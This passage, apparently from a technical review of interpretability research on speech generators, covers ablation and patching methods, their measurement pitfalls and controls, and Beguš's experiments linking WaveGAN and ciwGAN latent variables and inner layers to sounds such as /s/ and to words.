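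On sentences not used to choose the components, the copied outputs restored 74 to 88 percent of the change in an internal emotion score. Putting neutral values back into the same components removed 75 to 86 percent of that change. The pitch of the speech also changed, rising by 2.8 semitones for anger and 3.6 for happiness, and falling by 1.0 for sadness.

For comparison, the researchers pushed the residual stream directly along the emotion's direction. This moved the internal score at least as far, but changed the pitch by only 17 to 27 percent as much. Someone who measured only the internal score would have judged the two interventions about equal.

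### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching thousands of units one at a time is slow, but gradient attribution estimates all their effects in one backward pass through the network. The gradient is the rate at which the outcome changes when a unit changes slightly, and multiplying it by the change that patching would make to the unit gives the estimate. Du, Shi and colleagues used such estimates to choose which components to patch.

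The method assumes that the outcome changes linearly with a unit's activation. Suppose the outcome is the square of the activation, and we raise the activation from 1 to 3. The outcome rises from 1 to 9, an increase of 8. But the gradient at 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the change in activation, which is also 2, gives an estimate of only 4.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. In this example, the term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 8. In a real network, the corrected estimate is still approximate.

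Zhang and Wang's experiments on text models showed that most of the error in a component's estimated effect comes from nonlinear functions later in the network. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Checking only whether the unit itself behaves linearly would therefore miss most of the error. Zhang and Wang suggest estimating every component's effect, then correcting the estimates with a relatively large curvature term. For a short list of /s/ units, direct patching is safer still.

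In text-to-speech models, the gradient can't pass from the finished sound back through the choice of a token, because that choice is all-or-nothing. Experimenters can instead compute the gradient from the probability of the next token. In WaveGAN, the gradient can pass from the waveform back to every unit.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit is necessary for a sound if the sound disappears without it, and sufficient if activating the unit makes the sound appear. In the invented example below, 97 of 100 "spit" outputs and 2 of 100 "pit" outputs have an audible /s/ before any change to the unit.

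| Unit | "Spit" outputs with /s/ after removing the unit | "Pit" outputs with /s/ after driving the unit | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 4 | Yes | No |
| D | 95 | 83 | No | Yes |
| E | 9 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 96 | 3 | No | No |

Unit C may affect the sound only in combination with another unit. It might set the frequency of the hiss while another unit turns the hiss on, so activating C alone does nothing. Unit D can produce an /s/, but another unit can do so without it, so removing both might take the /s/ away. Unit F is active when the sound occurs but does not detectably help to produce it.

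*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues against calling a set of components "the" mechanism because changing it changes a model's behaviour, as researchers sometimes do. Other components may be equally able to produce the behaviour, and the model may not need the ones the researchers found.

Even a unit that passes both tests may be only the last step in a longer process. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with a text model's response to "Nobel Peace". The word inputs, an attention head and a later neuron are all necessary, but restoring the neuron alone is sufficient, because the others act through it. Similarly, driving a feature map just before WaveGAN's waveform might add a hiss without showing how earlier layers determined that the word would contain one.

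### Measuring what happened to the sound

The easiest measurement uses a speech recogniser. Word error rate adds up the wrong, missing and extra words in its transcript and divides by the number of words in the text, so many extra words can push it above 100 percent. It is a coarse measure for a single phoneme, because "spit" counts as one error whether the recogniser writes "pit", "split" or "cat". A phoneme recogniser gives more detail, since it can show whether the /s/ disappeared or became a "sh".

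Acoustic measurements, such as F0, the length of a silence or the amount of high-frequency noise, don't depend on recognising a word, but they can still mislead when the audio is badly damaged. For example, if an ablation fills the whole recording with hiss, high-frequency energy goes up, which could look like more /s/.

Human listeners are the best judges of what people hear, provided they don't know which clips the experimenter changed. Asking them to write down the word is better than asking whether they hear an /s/, because the second question suggests an answer. Zhao and colleagues gave 100 pairs of clips to 20 listeners, who on average thought the altered clip expressed the intended emotion better in 62 percent of comparisons and the original in 27 percent. Du, Shi and colleagues had only one listener, who preferred the altered clip in all 24 trials.

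### How an automatic scorer can be wrong

A recogniser can mask the effect of a successful ablation. If a model says "she pit out the seed", the recogniser may write "spit" because it fits the sentence. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) cites work by Luo and Wan in which a recogniser masked speech-synthesis mistakes by writing the intended text. Testing with isolated words and nonwords reduces this risk because they give the recogniser less context.

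Recognisers also mistranscribe some correct speech. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* finds that they can miss rare words even in human recordings, and checks for this by running the same recogniser on a human reading of the sentence. *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026) reports that Whisper sometimes mistranscribes a lengthened stressed syllable and writes a deliberate pause as punctuation. So if removing a unit slows the speech, the measured word error rate may rise even though every phoneme is still present.

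Automatic transcripts are riskier when the audio is badly damaged. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that recognisers sometimes produce fluent text unrelated to the sound. Such a transcript could make it seem that an ablation replaced one word with another when it really produced noise. Results can also depend on who is listening. In *I Know You're Listening* (2025), Whisper's errors on synthetic speech didn't match those of people listening in a second language.

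The source of the transcript also matters. Zhao and colleagues calculated word error rate from the text that their models generate alongside the speech. This shows whether the model changed the sentence, but not whether the audio is garbled.

### Controls for an ablation experiment

Removing any set of units may damage the speech, so the experimenter also needs to remove random units for comparison. These should come from the same layers and be about as active as the chosen ones, because switching off a nearly inactive unit hardly changes anything. In the IndexTTS2 experiment, random sets with the same size and mix of components restored 28 to 42 percent of the change in the emotion score on average, so a result of 40 percent would have been unremarkable. The chosen components restored more of the change than any of the 20 random sets for every emotion, although the researchers hadn't matched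 the sets for activity.

Zhao and colleagues also used random neurons for comparison. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, doubling the activations of the selected neurons raised the share of outputs with the intended emotion by 4.3 or 3.6 percentage points, depending on which AI model judged the result. The gains for random neurons were 0.5 and 0.0 percentage points. In a second model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the selected neurons had almost no effect.

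A dose curve shows what happens as the intervention gets stronger. If a unit contributes to /s/, the sound should usually weaken gradually as the experimenter turns the unit down. A sudden change only at an extreme setting may mean that the model has broken. When Zhao and colleagues tripled the activations instead of doubling them, the emotion gain grew to 8.9 or 20.7 points, but word error rate rose from 30 to 204 percent. An automatic rating of naturalness fell only from 3.99 to 3.91 out of 5, so that rating alone would not have revealed the problem.

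The experimenter must also check that other sounds are intact. For an /s/ unit, the most useful checks are on similar sounds such as /f/, /z/ and "sh", along with vowels, pitch and speaking rate. *TTS-CtrlNet* (2025), for example, reports that skipping certain blocks in the text-to-speech model F5-TTS increased word errors and also made the voice less like the intended speaker. Those blocks clearly matter, but the test doesn't link them specifically to either property.

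*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) combines a dose curve with this kind of check. The researchers switched off more and more of the neurons associated with a label and looked for the range where accuracy had begun to fall for that label but not yet for the others. For /s/, this would be the range where accuracy has begun to fall for /s/ but not yet for other sounds such as /f/.

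Finally, the changed activations should stay close to values the unit takes in normal speech, for instance below the 99th percentile of its recorded activations. Experimenters sometimes set WaveGAN's latent variables far outside the training range to make an effect easier to hear, but the generator may behave differently there than it normally does. Even if fifty units are each set within their normal range, the combination may be unusual, because those units may never all be high at once in normal speech.

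### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that prefer one class are more important than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is its average activation for its favourite class and *b* its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. They then ablated units one at a time and measured the effect on the network's overall error.

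In a network that classified handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to its importance (correlation 0.095). In networks trained on small photographs, more selective units tended to be less important (correlation −0.428).

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes later work that confirmed this result for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when many units are ablated together. Redundancy could explain the difference, since a network can lose one of two similar units without much harm. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another approach, in which Leavitt and Morcos discouraged selectivity during training. The networks didn't need selectivity to perform well, and in some cases it made them worse.

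For speech, a high selectivity score can't replace an ablation test. Overall error is the wrong measure when testing an /s/ unit, because if /s/ fills only 5 percent of the speech, removing a unit that is essential for that sound could still change the total error very little.

### Models that compensate for a missing part

An ablation can also make an important unit look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers from a text model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. In one example, when they removed layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer than before. This compensation, called self-repair, was only partial. Some later blocks of neurons also normally made the answer less likely, and this effect weakened after the ablation.

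Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, have since found that layers counteract one another even when nothing is removed. In five of seven families of text models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had added. One of these families was Qwen2, which is closely related to the language model in CosyVoice 2. Further experiments showed that a layer takes away more when the layer before it adds more.

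Ablating a layer could understate its contribution if the next layer normally cancels part of it. Suppose one layer adds 10 to the signal for /s/ and the next subtracts 3, leaving 7. Removing the first layer's contribution also stops the subtraction, so the signal falls by 7 instead of 10.

If an ablation spoils the first token of an /s/, a text-to-speech model may also recover by producing the /s/ one token later, because the letter is still in the text. Experimenters can look for hidden contributions by ablating several candidate units together, or by holding later layers at their original values so they can't compensate.

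### What researchers have removed from speech models so far

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ablated units in a speech generator to remove one phoneme or word. Other interventions provide related evidence. Lin and colleagues removed property neurons from a speech encoder, and Koriagin and colleagues steered SAE features in CosyVoice 3, which raised the probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79.

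The closest ablation experiment used a network that repeats words as phoneme symbols, without producing sound. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, trained it on 30,000 English words and then set each of its 128 recurrent units to zero, one at a time. Most of these ablations caused errors in fewer than 20 percent of the test words. Removing unit 49 caused errors in up to 80 percent. The network stopped too early, especially on long words, rather than dropping a particular phoneme. An experimenter who tested only words ending in /t/ might therefore have mistaken unit 49 for one that specifically helps produce /t/.

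Aparin and colleagues tried to remove one sound from models that process audio but don't generate it. They removed SAE features until a classifier could no longer recognise the spoken letter "A", and checked whether it still recognised other vowels. Erasing a speech concept generally required removing hundreds or thousands of features. A generator might likewise spread an /s/ over so many units that ablating one would not remove it.

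Other researchers have made changes to the codes that represent speech rather than to a model's hidden units. Some systems describe each moment with several layers of codes, each adding detail that the previous layers left out. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, studied Mimi, which has eight layers and uses one code per layer for every 80 milliseconds. They replaced every code in a chosen layer with the same constant and measured the effect on word errors, but this is too broad to target one phoneme. Their analysis of the first layer suggests that removing a phoneme code by code would also be hard. On average, a code matched its most common phoneme about 89 percent of the time, but each phoneme was spread over several codes. The codes for /s/ were almost completely different in the two sentences they compared, so codes chosen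 from one sentence might miss the /s/ in another. All eight layers also carried information about phonemes.

An informal, undated post, *Interpy experiments on Qwen3-TTS*, describes similar tests on the 16 code layers of another text-to-speech system, using five clips from each of ten speakers. A probe trained on the first layer identified the speaker 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and one trained on the second layer did so about 30 percent of the time. Setting the second layer to zero reduced speaker identification more than zeroing any other layer did. Swapping the second and third layers between speakers moved a measure of voice identity about 80 percent of the way to the other speaker, whereas swapping the first layer mainly changed the words.

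The post's author suggests that the first layer carries words, the next two carry the speaker's identity, and the rest carry style. The swaps give some support to the division between words and voice, but the author reports no comparable test for style. The zeroing test measured only speaker identification, so it can't show which codes the system needs to produce an /s/.

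## Which input variables make a small speech generator say a given sound or word?

WaveGAN's output depends entirely on the generator's 100 latent variables, so an experimenter who wants an /s/ has to find out which of them affect that sound. Gašper Beguš, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have done most of this work. They began with an ordinary WaveGAN and later changed the training so that some of the inputs would come to represent whole words.

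### Seven variables linked to /s/

For the first study, *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, Beguš (2020) cut 5,463 short pieces of speech from TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 American speakers reading sentences aloud. Each piece was the beginning of a word and contained a /p/, /t/ or /k/ followed by a vowel. About 10 percent also had an /s/ in front, like the "spi" in "spit".

The trained generator produced mostly recognisable syllables. It had partly learned that English speakers shorten the puff of air after a stop when an /s/ comes first. With an /s/, the puff was on average 32 milliseconds shorter in the training recordings and 23 milliseconds shorter in the generated ones. In 19 of 156 generated syllables with an /s/, the puff was longer than in any training recording with an /s/, so the generator wasn't just replaying recordings.

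Beguš generated 3,800 outputs from random inputs and labelled them himself. An /s/ occurred in 271 of them, or 7 percent. He then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of an /s/ from the latent variables, *z*₁ to *z*₁₀₀:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂ + … + β₁₀₀*z*₁₀₀.

If β₁₁ is far from zero, the chance of an /s/ changes a lot as *z*₁₁ moves from −1 to 1. Beguš also tried versions that allowed curved relationships, but the curves were nearly straight. The versions gave similar rankings, with a clear drop after the first seven variables.

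A link between a latent variable and a sound is stronger evidence of cause than a link between an inner neuron and a sound, which can rise together because both depend on the same inputs. The latent variables are those inputs, and each is drawn independently at random, so a link between *z*₁₁ and /s/ can only be an effect of *z*₁₁, a coincidence or a labelling mistake. Coincidence is a real possibility here, because 271 examples of /s/ are few for estimating 100 effects. Beguš therefore tested the seven variables by setting them directly.

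| Setting | Outputs with /s/ |
|---|---|
| All 100 variables random | 271 of 3,800 (7%) |
| The seven variables at 1 or −1, the rest random | 73 of 100 |
| *z*₁₁ at −15, the rest random | 87 of 100 |
| *z*₁₁ at −25, the rest random | 96 of 100 |

In the second row, each variable is set to the end of its range that favours /s/. Each value is within the training range, but a random draw would put all seven variables within 0.1 of these ends only about once in 1.3 billion tries.

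Beguš also set 31 variables to 4.5 or −4.5, one at a time, and labelled 100 outputs for each. Variables with larger regression estimates generally produced more /s/. Several with small estimates, such as *z*₄ and *z*₉₀, left the rate close to the usual 7 percent, so extreme values raise the rate only for some variables.

Beguš also moved each of the seven variables from one extreme to the other in small steps, keeping the other 99 constant. The hiss of the /s/ gradually became quieter relative to the vowel, then disappeared. Often the puff of air of a plain /p/, /t/ or /k/ took its place. Only *z*₇₄ had no significant effect on the loudness of the hiss, though it seemed to affect the frequencies. Near the extremes, the hiss also sounded different depending on which variable was producing it. He suggests that the seven variables jointly control whether there is an /s/, while each has its own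 effect on the quality of the sound. These differences were clear only near the extremes, so it's uncertain how much they matter in ordinary outputs.

### What a setting of −25 can prove

Training used only values between −1 and 1. A value of −15 or −25 has such a strong effect because it can outweigh the other latent variables in the generator's first layer, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose all 100 weights leading to one number in that layer have the same size, *w*. With random inputs, the 99 variables other than *z*₁₁ together typically shift that number up or down by about 5.7*w*. Setting *z*₁₁ to −1 shifts it by only *w*, while −15 shifts it by 15*w* and −25 by 25*w*.

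But the discriminator never evaluated outputs at such settings during training, so nothing ensured that they would sound like speech. In all 100 outputs at −25, the hiss reached the largest value the waveform can take. The 96 percent result shows that *z*₁₁ can force an /s/, but not that it usually determines whether an output contains one. Setting *z*₁₁ to −1 produces only what Beguš and Zhou call a modest increase.

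Extreme settings of two other variables, *z*₄₁ and *z*₉₈, can mislead. Setting either to 4.5, with the right sign, produced many outputs with an /s/, but the hiss faded out as the value moved back toward the training range, before reaching it. Beguš warns that such effects may be side effects of something else the variable does. He concentrated on the seven variables because they affect /s/ both inside and outside the range. More generally, extreme settings are useful for amplifying an effect already present at normal values, but they are poor evidence for an effect that appears only at the extremes.

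### Training a generator so that its inputs stand for words

Training an ordinary WaveGAN does not encourage its latent variables to have meanings that people would recognise. *CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš, 2020) added this encouragement. In ciwGAN, some of the inputs form a latent code, in which one variable is 1 and the others are 0. Five code variables give five possible codes, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The other 95 inputs are random, as in WaveGAN.

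A third network, called the Q-network, receives the generated sound and estimates which code the generator used. It has almost the same structure as the discriminator, but its last layer gives a probability for each code. Training adjusts both the Q-network and the generator to make these estimates more accurate. The generator is therefore trained to produce output that sounds like the real recordings and also reveals the code.

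Beguš and Zhou write the whole objective as

min over *G* and *Q*, max over *D*, of E[*D*(*x*)] − E[*D*(*G*(*z*, *c*))] − λ E[log *Q*(*G*(*z*, *c*))].

Here *x* is a real recording, *G*(*z*, *c*) is the sound generated from random variables *z* and code *c*, and *D* is the discriminator's score for how real a sound is. E is an average over many examples. The first two terms come from WaveGAN and train the generator and discriminator against each other. In the last term, *Q*(*G*(*z*, *c*)) is the probability that the Q-network assigns to the correct code, and λ sets this term's weight.

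The cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the Q-network assigns to the correct code, so it is small when that probability is high. With five codes, random guessing corresponds to a probability of 0.2 and a cross-entropy of 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.11. Lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the mutual information between code and sound, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

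The three networks are trained without labels showing which word each recording contains. The recordings in the first experiment contained only five words: "oily", "rag", "suit", "water" and "year". The generator's sounds have to pass as real recordings, and different words differ in many ways at once, so producing a different word for each code is an easy way to make the codes distinguishable. In principle, the generator could instead use the code for something else, such as loudness or the pitch of the voice.

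The experiment's design made this solution especially convenient. It used as many codes as words and about 640 recordings of each word, and every recording contained exactly one word, cut out of its sentence by hand. Beguš acknowledges that the method works best when the numbers of codes and words match.

### How closely the codes match the words

To test the trained generator, Beguš set the active code variable to 2 and generated 100 outputs for each code. A phonetically trained listener who didn't know the details of the experiment transcribed the outputs.

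| Word assigned to the code | Most frequent output | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| "rag" | "rag" (98%) | None |
| "water" | "water" (84%) | "oily" (10%) |
| "suit" | "suit" (72%) | "year" (21%) |
| "year" | "year" (70%) | "suit" (12%) |
| "oily" | "water" (61%) | "oily" (26%) |

Four of the five codes mostly produced the word assigned to them. The fifth produced "water" more than twice as often as "oily", but Beguš assigned it to "oily" because another code was better at producing "water". With further training, the share of its outputs that were "oily" rose to 37 percent.

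The mistakes were between "suit" and "year" and between "water" and "oily". Some outputs mixed the words in a pair, such as "sear", which begins like "suit" and ends like "year". "Sear" may come from four training recordings in which "year" sounded like "shear". The generator also produced "watery", which wasn't in the training data.

A second model had ten words and ten codes. Nine of the words had a code that produced them in 39 to 99 percent of outputs. The tenth, "rag", had no clear code of its own. The code that produced it most often did so in only about 20 percent of its outputs and produced "dark" more often.

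These results show that a generator can learn to organise its inputs by word without any labels. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because ciwGAN's designer built it so that training would push each code to stand for one word. In the WaveGAN without a Q-network, even the sound /s/ depended on at least seven variables. A "water" code in ciwGAN therefore gives little reason to expect a "water" unit in a generator that was not trained to develop one.

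### Binary codes and a larger vocabulary

FiwGAN is a version of the same design with binary codes. Several code variables can be on at once, so three variables give eight codes. Beguš trained this model on eight words and at first set the active variables to 2. Six words had a clear code, but these codes produced the right word only about half the time.

Raising the active variables to 15 made the results much more consistent. The codes for "ask", "carry", "dark" and "water" each produced their word in all 100 outputs, although the "water" outputs were shortened. The code for "greasy" did so in 93. The code for "suit" produced an /s/, a vowel and a /t/ in 87, but the vowel was wrong. Another code produced what seemed to be a blend of "like" and "year". The last code, (0, 0, 0), had no clear word and no active variables to raise.

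When a code was set to 15, its outputs were nearly identical, even though the other 97 variables still varied at random. Beguš takes these outputs to be prototypes, the network's underlying representations of the words. But we would expect little variation at such high values whatever the network had learned, because the code's contribution to the first layer is much larger than that of the random variables. The more informative result is that most of the outputs were still recognisable words.

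A binary code also lets several words share one variable. The first variable was on for "ask", "greasy" and "suit", the three words with an /s/. It was also on for one other word, "dark", which had some /s/-like noise after the /k/ in about 27 percent of the training recordings that Beguš checked. Given the code for "dark", the network sometimes produced "start", a word it had never received.

The first variable may therefore stand for /s/. Beguš calculates that assigning codes at random would put four such words together 8.6 percent of the time. A coincidence is probably more likely than that, because he noticed the pattern after training and other groups of words also share a sound.

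He then trained a fiwGAN on every word in TIMIT, which meant 54,378 recordings of about 6,229 different words. Thirteen binary variables gave 8,192 codes, so the number of codes no longer matched the number of words. He examined 70 codes, with the active variables at 1 or 1.1:

- **29 codes** mostly produced one recognisable word.
- **27 codes** produced a fairly consistent sequence of sounds, such as /s/, /p/ and a vowel, but no word he could identify.
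- **14 codes** produced unclear and varied sounds.

Some common words had more than one code; "is", for example, had three of the 70. Codes therefore still partly corresponded to words in a much harder task, although Beguš labelled these outputs himself and tested less than 1 percent of the codes.

Values far outside the training range produced unintelligible sound in this model, so extreme values do not work for every model of this design, although they worked in the smaller ones. Beguš and Zhou suggest that the usable range depends on the amount and variety of training data.

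### A code for copying a syllable

A latent code can also control a change that applies to many words. Many languages use reduplication, in which speakers copy part of a word. For example, "para" may become "papara" and "mura" may become "mumura". The added sounds depend on the word, so the same prefix can't be used for every word.

In *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), Beguš trained a ciwGAN with two codes on 996 bare and reduplicated items. The training data was in random order and didn't pair bare forms with their reduplicated forms. The network learned to associate one code with bare forms and the other with reduplicated ones. Beguš and Zhou report that, with the active variable set to 5, the first code produced bare forms 98 percent of the time and the second produced reduplicated forms 87 percent of the time.

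Beguš also moved the code gradually from one setting to the other. According to Beguš and Zhou, about half of the outputs that changed from bare to reduplicated kept the same word and added a syllable, as when "piru" became "pepiru". Such cases made up a quarter of all outputs. So in many other cases, changing the code did not simply add a copied syllable.

The training data contained bare words beginning with /s/, such as "siji", but none of their reduplicated forms. To see whether the generator could still produce them, Beguš used the reduplication code and set latent variables that favour /s/ to extreme values. The generator produced new reduplicated forms, and Beguš and Zhou give "sesiji" as an example.

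Beguš concludes that the network learned a general pattern of copying. The result rules out pure memorisation, since there were no such forms to memorise. But the explanation may be simpler than a rule that copies the first consonant. The /s/ setting might add a hiss wherever the generator is about to produce a consonant, which could turn both the original consonant and its copy into /s/. Comparing the result with other withheld consonants, produced without forcing a particular sound, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

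### One weight matrix for each input

All these experiments changed the inputs and examined the finished sound. Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, instead examined the weights of the generator's first layer, where each latent variable still has its own set of weights. They used a ciwGAN with nine codes for nine words, plus 91 random variables.

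Each input has its own matrix of weights, *W*, with 1,024 rows for the layer's channels and 16 columns for its time steps. The layer's output is the sum of these 100 matrices, each multiplied by the value of its input, plus a fixed matrix *B* called the bias:

*H* = *B* + *z*₁*W*₁ + *z*₂*W*₂ + … + *z*₁₀₀*W*₁₀₀.

The 100 inputs in this formula include the nine code variables. An active code variable is 1, so it adds its whole matrix to the sum, while the other eight add nothing. The equation gives the layer's output before any ReLU. The model in this study had no ReLU at this point, so the next layer received *H* unchanged.

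Šegedin and Beguš first compared the sizes of the weights. On average, each of the nine code variables had larger weights than any of the random variables. The weights were largest at the time steps that correspond to the first half of the sound, where the training files contained the word. Researchers can use this comparison to find influential inputs quickly, without labelling thousands of outputs, but they can't use it to learn what an input does.

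Because each matrix has the same shape as *H*, the researchers also fed single matrices into the convolutional layers in place of the whole layer's output. Each of the nine code matrices produced a different one of the nine training words. The matrices for the nine random variables with the largest average weights produced no recognisable words.

The two tests behind this contrast are not quite equivalent. Feeding in a code's matrix alone is the same as setting that code to 1 and every random variable to 0, then leaving out the bias, so it resembles a normal input except for the missing bias. Feeding in a random variable's matrix alone means that no code is active, which never happens in training. Šegedin and Beguš describe these outputs as only approximations of what the variables normally do. A random variable might change the vowel or the voice of a word even if it cannot produce a word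 alone. Testing this would require adding its matrix to a code's matrix and comparing the sound with and without it.

### Vowels that different words share

Šegedin and Beguš tested whether the code for a word such as "greasy" is one indivisible pattern or reuses pieces that also appear in other words. They split the code matrices into their 16 columns, one for each time step, and fed individual columns into the convolutional layers. They looked for columns that produced only a vowel and found 12, one for each vowel in the nine words.

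They then compared the 1,024 weights in each of these columns. Columns for high vowels, which speakers make with the tongue near the roof of the mouth, mostly resembled one another. The column for the first vowel of "greasy" was positively correlated with the one for "beer" and negatively correlated with the ones for "wash", "dark" and "water". The last vowel of "carry" was an exception. It resembled the other high vowels less, and the sound it produced was also unusual. (The paper's description of the training data does not list "beer", "wash" or "dark", so the exact set of nine words is unclear.)

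The network was not explicitly trained to reuse vowels, and the Q-network's task might even have favoured making the words as different as possible. Some sharing is still expected, because all the columns pass through the same convolutional filters and similar inputs are an easy way to produce similar sounds. The comparison covers 12 columns from one trained model, so it is better evidence for a broad difference between high and low vowels than for a separate pattern for every vowel.

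The columns also contained traces of neighbouring sounds. The second vowel of "greasy" and the vowel of "suit" both follow an /s/. Each vowel's column produced only a vowel when the researchers used it alone. When they filled three positions in a row with these two columns, all eight possible combinations, including three copies of the same column, produced an /s/ followed by a vowel.

To locate the /s/, the researchers divided the 1,024 channels of the tripled "greasy" column into 16 groups of 64 and set all but one group at a time to zero. Some groups produced only a hiss, some only a vowel, and others both. So the vowel's column already contained information about the /s/, partly in separate channels, even though the /s/ was inaudible when the column was used alone.

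Context matters so much partly because of the generator's structure. One column nominally covers 64 milliseconds of sound, but tracing WaveGAN's filters forward shows that it can affect about half a second. The sound at any moment therefore depends on several neighbouring columns, which overlap heavily. The experiment used only vowels that follow an /s/. If three copies of the vowel from "water" also produced a hiss, the /s/ would be more likely to come from the repetition than from a trace of the original word.

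## Where does the sound appear in the generator's inner layers?

WaveGAN's fully connected layer feeds five convolutional layers, the last of which outputs the waveform. The other four together contain 960 feature maps. Beguš and Zhou plotted these maps for one output and could see little except the regular vibration of a vowel in the fourth layer. They got much clearer results by averaging each layer's feature maps into a single curve and measuring it as a phonetician would measure a recording.

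### Turning a layer into one curve

For a layer with *n* feature maps, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, the height of the curve at time step *t* is

*a*(*t*) = (*C*₁(*t*) + *C*₂(*t*) + … + *C*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

In layer 4, for example, the curve has 4,096 points, and each is the average of 64 values.

Ordinary speech software can analyse this curve because it has the same time axis as the sound. Each convolutional layer stretches the series it receives but keeps its order, so a point halfway along any curve lines up with the middle of the waveform. Beguš and Zhou filled in extra points to reach 16,000 per second, capped the values at 1 and saved the curve as an audio file. They could then measure its loudness, pitch and formants with Praat, a program for phonetic research.

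They averaged the values after ReLU, so negative values don't cancel positive ones. If two feature maps have values of 3 and −3 before ReLU, their average is 0, as if neither were active. ReLU changes the −3 to 0, which makes the average 1.5. The curve therefore shows how much activity there is at each moment but not which maps are active, so two sounds that use different maps equally strongly would look the same.

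Beguš and Zhou applied the method to three generators: the WaveGAN from the /s/ experiments, the ciwGAN trained on reduplication, and a deeper WaveGAN with nine inner convolutional layers. They trained the last on 559,992 recordings of 508 words from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech.

### Following one variable through the layers

In the first WaveGAN, negative values of *z*₁₁ make an /s/ more likely. Beguš and Zhou moved this variable from 5 to −15 in steps of 2 and kept the other 99 variables constant, which gave them 11 outputs and 11 curves for each layer.

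In layer 1, only four of the curve's 64 points rose as *z*₁₁ fell. In layer 2, these spikes became a more detailed pattern at the time of the hiss. In layer 3, the hiss was easier to tell apart from the vowel, and its activity grew relative to the vowel's. Layer 4 had irregular activity during the hiss, very little during the silence of the stop, and regular vibration during the vowel. The timing of all three matched the waveform almost perfectly.

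Since only *z*₁₁ changed, it must have caused both the spikes and the hiss. But the four spikes may not produce the hiss on their own. Every effect of *z*₁₁ on the sound passes through layer 1, but at the other 60 time steps some feature maps may have risen while others fell, leaving the average unchanged. An experimenter could check by copying the layer 1 values at only those four time steps from the run at −15 into the run at 5 and listening for an /s/.

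The growth of the spikes is unsurprising, because when one input to a network of ReLU layers becomes very large, activity tends to increase roughly in proportion to it. Nine of the 11 settings were outside the training range, and the other two, 1 and −1, were at its ends. The position of the spikes is more informative than their height, because it shows that *z*₁₁ affects particular moments as early as layer 1.

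Beguš and Zhou did the same with ciwGAN's code for reduplication, raising it from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. A few spikes in layer 1 seemed to correspond to the original vowel and its copy, but they were less distinct than the spikes for /s/. In later layers, a second stretch of vowel activity appeared, with similar-looking consonants on either side of the copied vowel. The silence of the stop was visible as early as layer 3.

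### How closely each layer matches the finished sound

To quantify these observations, Beguš and Zhou generated 25 random outputs from each WaveGAN and 30 from ciwGAN. They marked by hand the vowels in the WaveGAN outputs and all voiced sounds in the ciwGAN outputs, then compared each layer's curve with the waveform during those stretches.

Of the sound properties compared, vowel length in the inner layers matched the waveform best. In the first WaveGAN, the length of a vowel in layer 4 accounted for 97 percent of the variation in its length in the waveform (adjusted *R*² = 0.97). In layer 3, the boundaries between vowel, noise and silence were not clear enough to measure.

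For the other properties, they calculated correlations, where 1 means the two measurements rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Intensity is the sound's strength in decibels.

| Generator | Property | Four layers before the waveform | Three before | Two before | One before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ciwGAN (layers 1 to 4) | Intensity | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
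| ciwGAN (layers 1 to 4) | F0 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| ciwGAN (layer 4) | First formant | – | – | – | −0.38 |
| ciwGAN (layer 4) | Second formant | – | – | – | 0.40 |
| First WaveGAN (layers 3 and 4) | Intensity | – | – | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| First WaveGAN (layer 4) | F0 | – | – | – | 0.53 |
| Deeper WaveGAN (layers 6 to 9) | F0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Beguš and Zhou conclude that the generator starts with the rough outline of loudness and gradually adds faster vibrations, first pitch and then formants. The trend is clear for pitch in both ciwGAN and the deeper WaveGAN, but the individual numbers are uncertain. In the first WaveGAN, they measured pitch at ten points in each vowel and pooled the results, so 25 outputs gave at most 250 pairs of measurements. If all 250 were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.53 would be about 0.43 to 0.61. But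 neighbouring points in a vowel have similar pitch, and treating each output as a single observation widens the interval to between 0.17 and 0.77. Pooling also makes it unclear whether the correlation reflects the rise and fall of pitch within a vowel or only the difference between high and low voices.

Beguš and Zhou report that the software often measured the pitch in ciwGAN's layer 4 as double or half its true value. They marked vowel length separately in the corresponding layer of WaveGAN and in the waveform, but knowing where a vowel ended in one could have influenced where they marked its end in the other. They measured pitch and intensity using the vowel boundaries from the finished sound, so those correlations don't show that the vowel can be found from the inner layer alone.

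### Why the last inner layer has to resemble the sound

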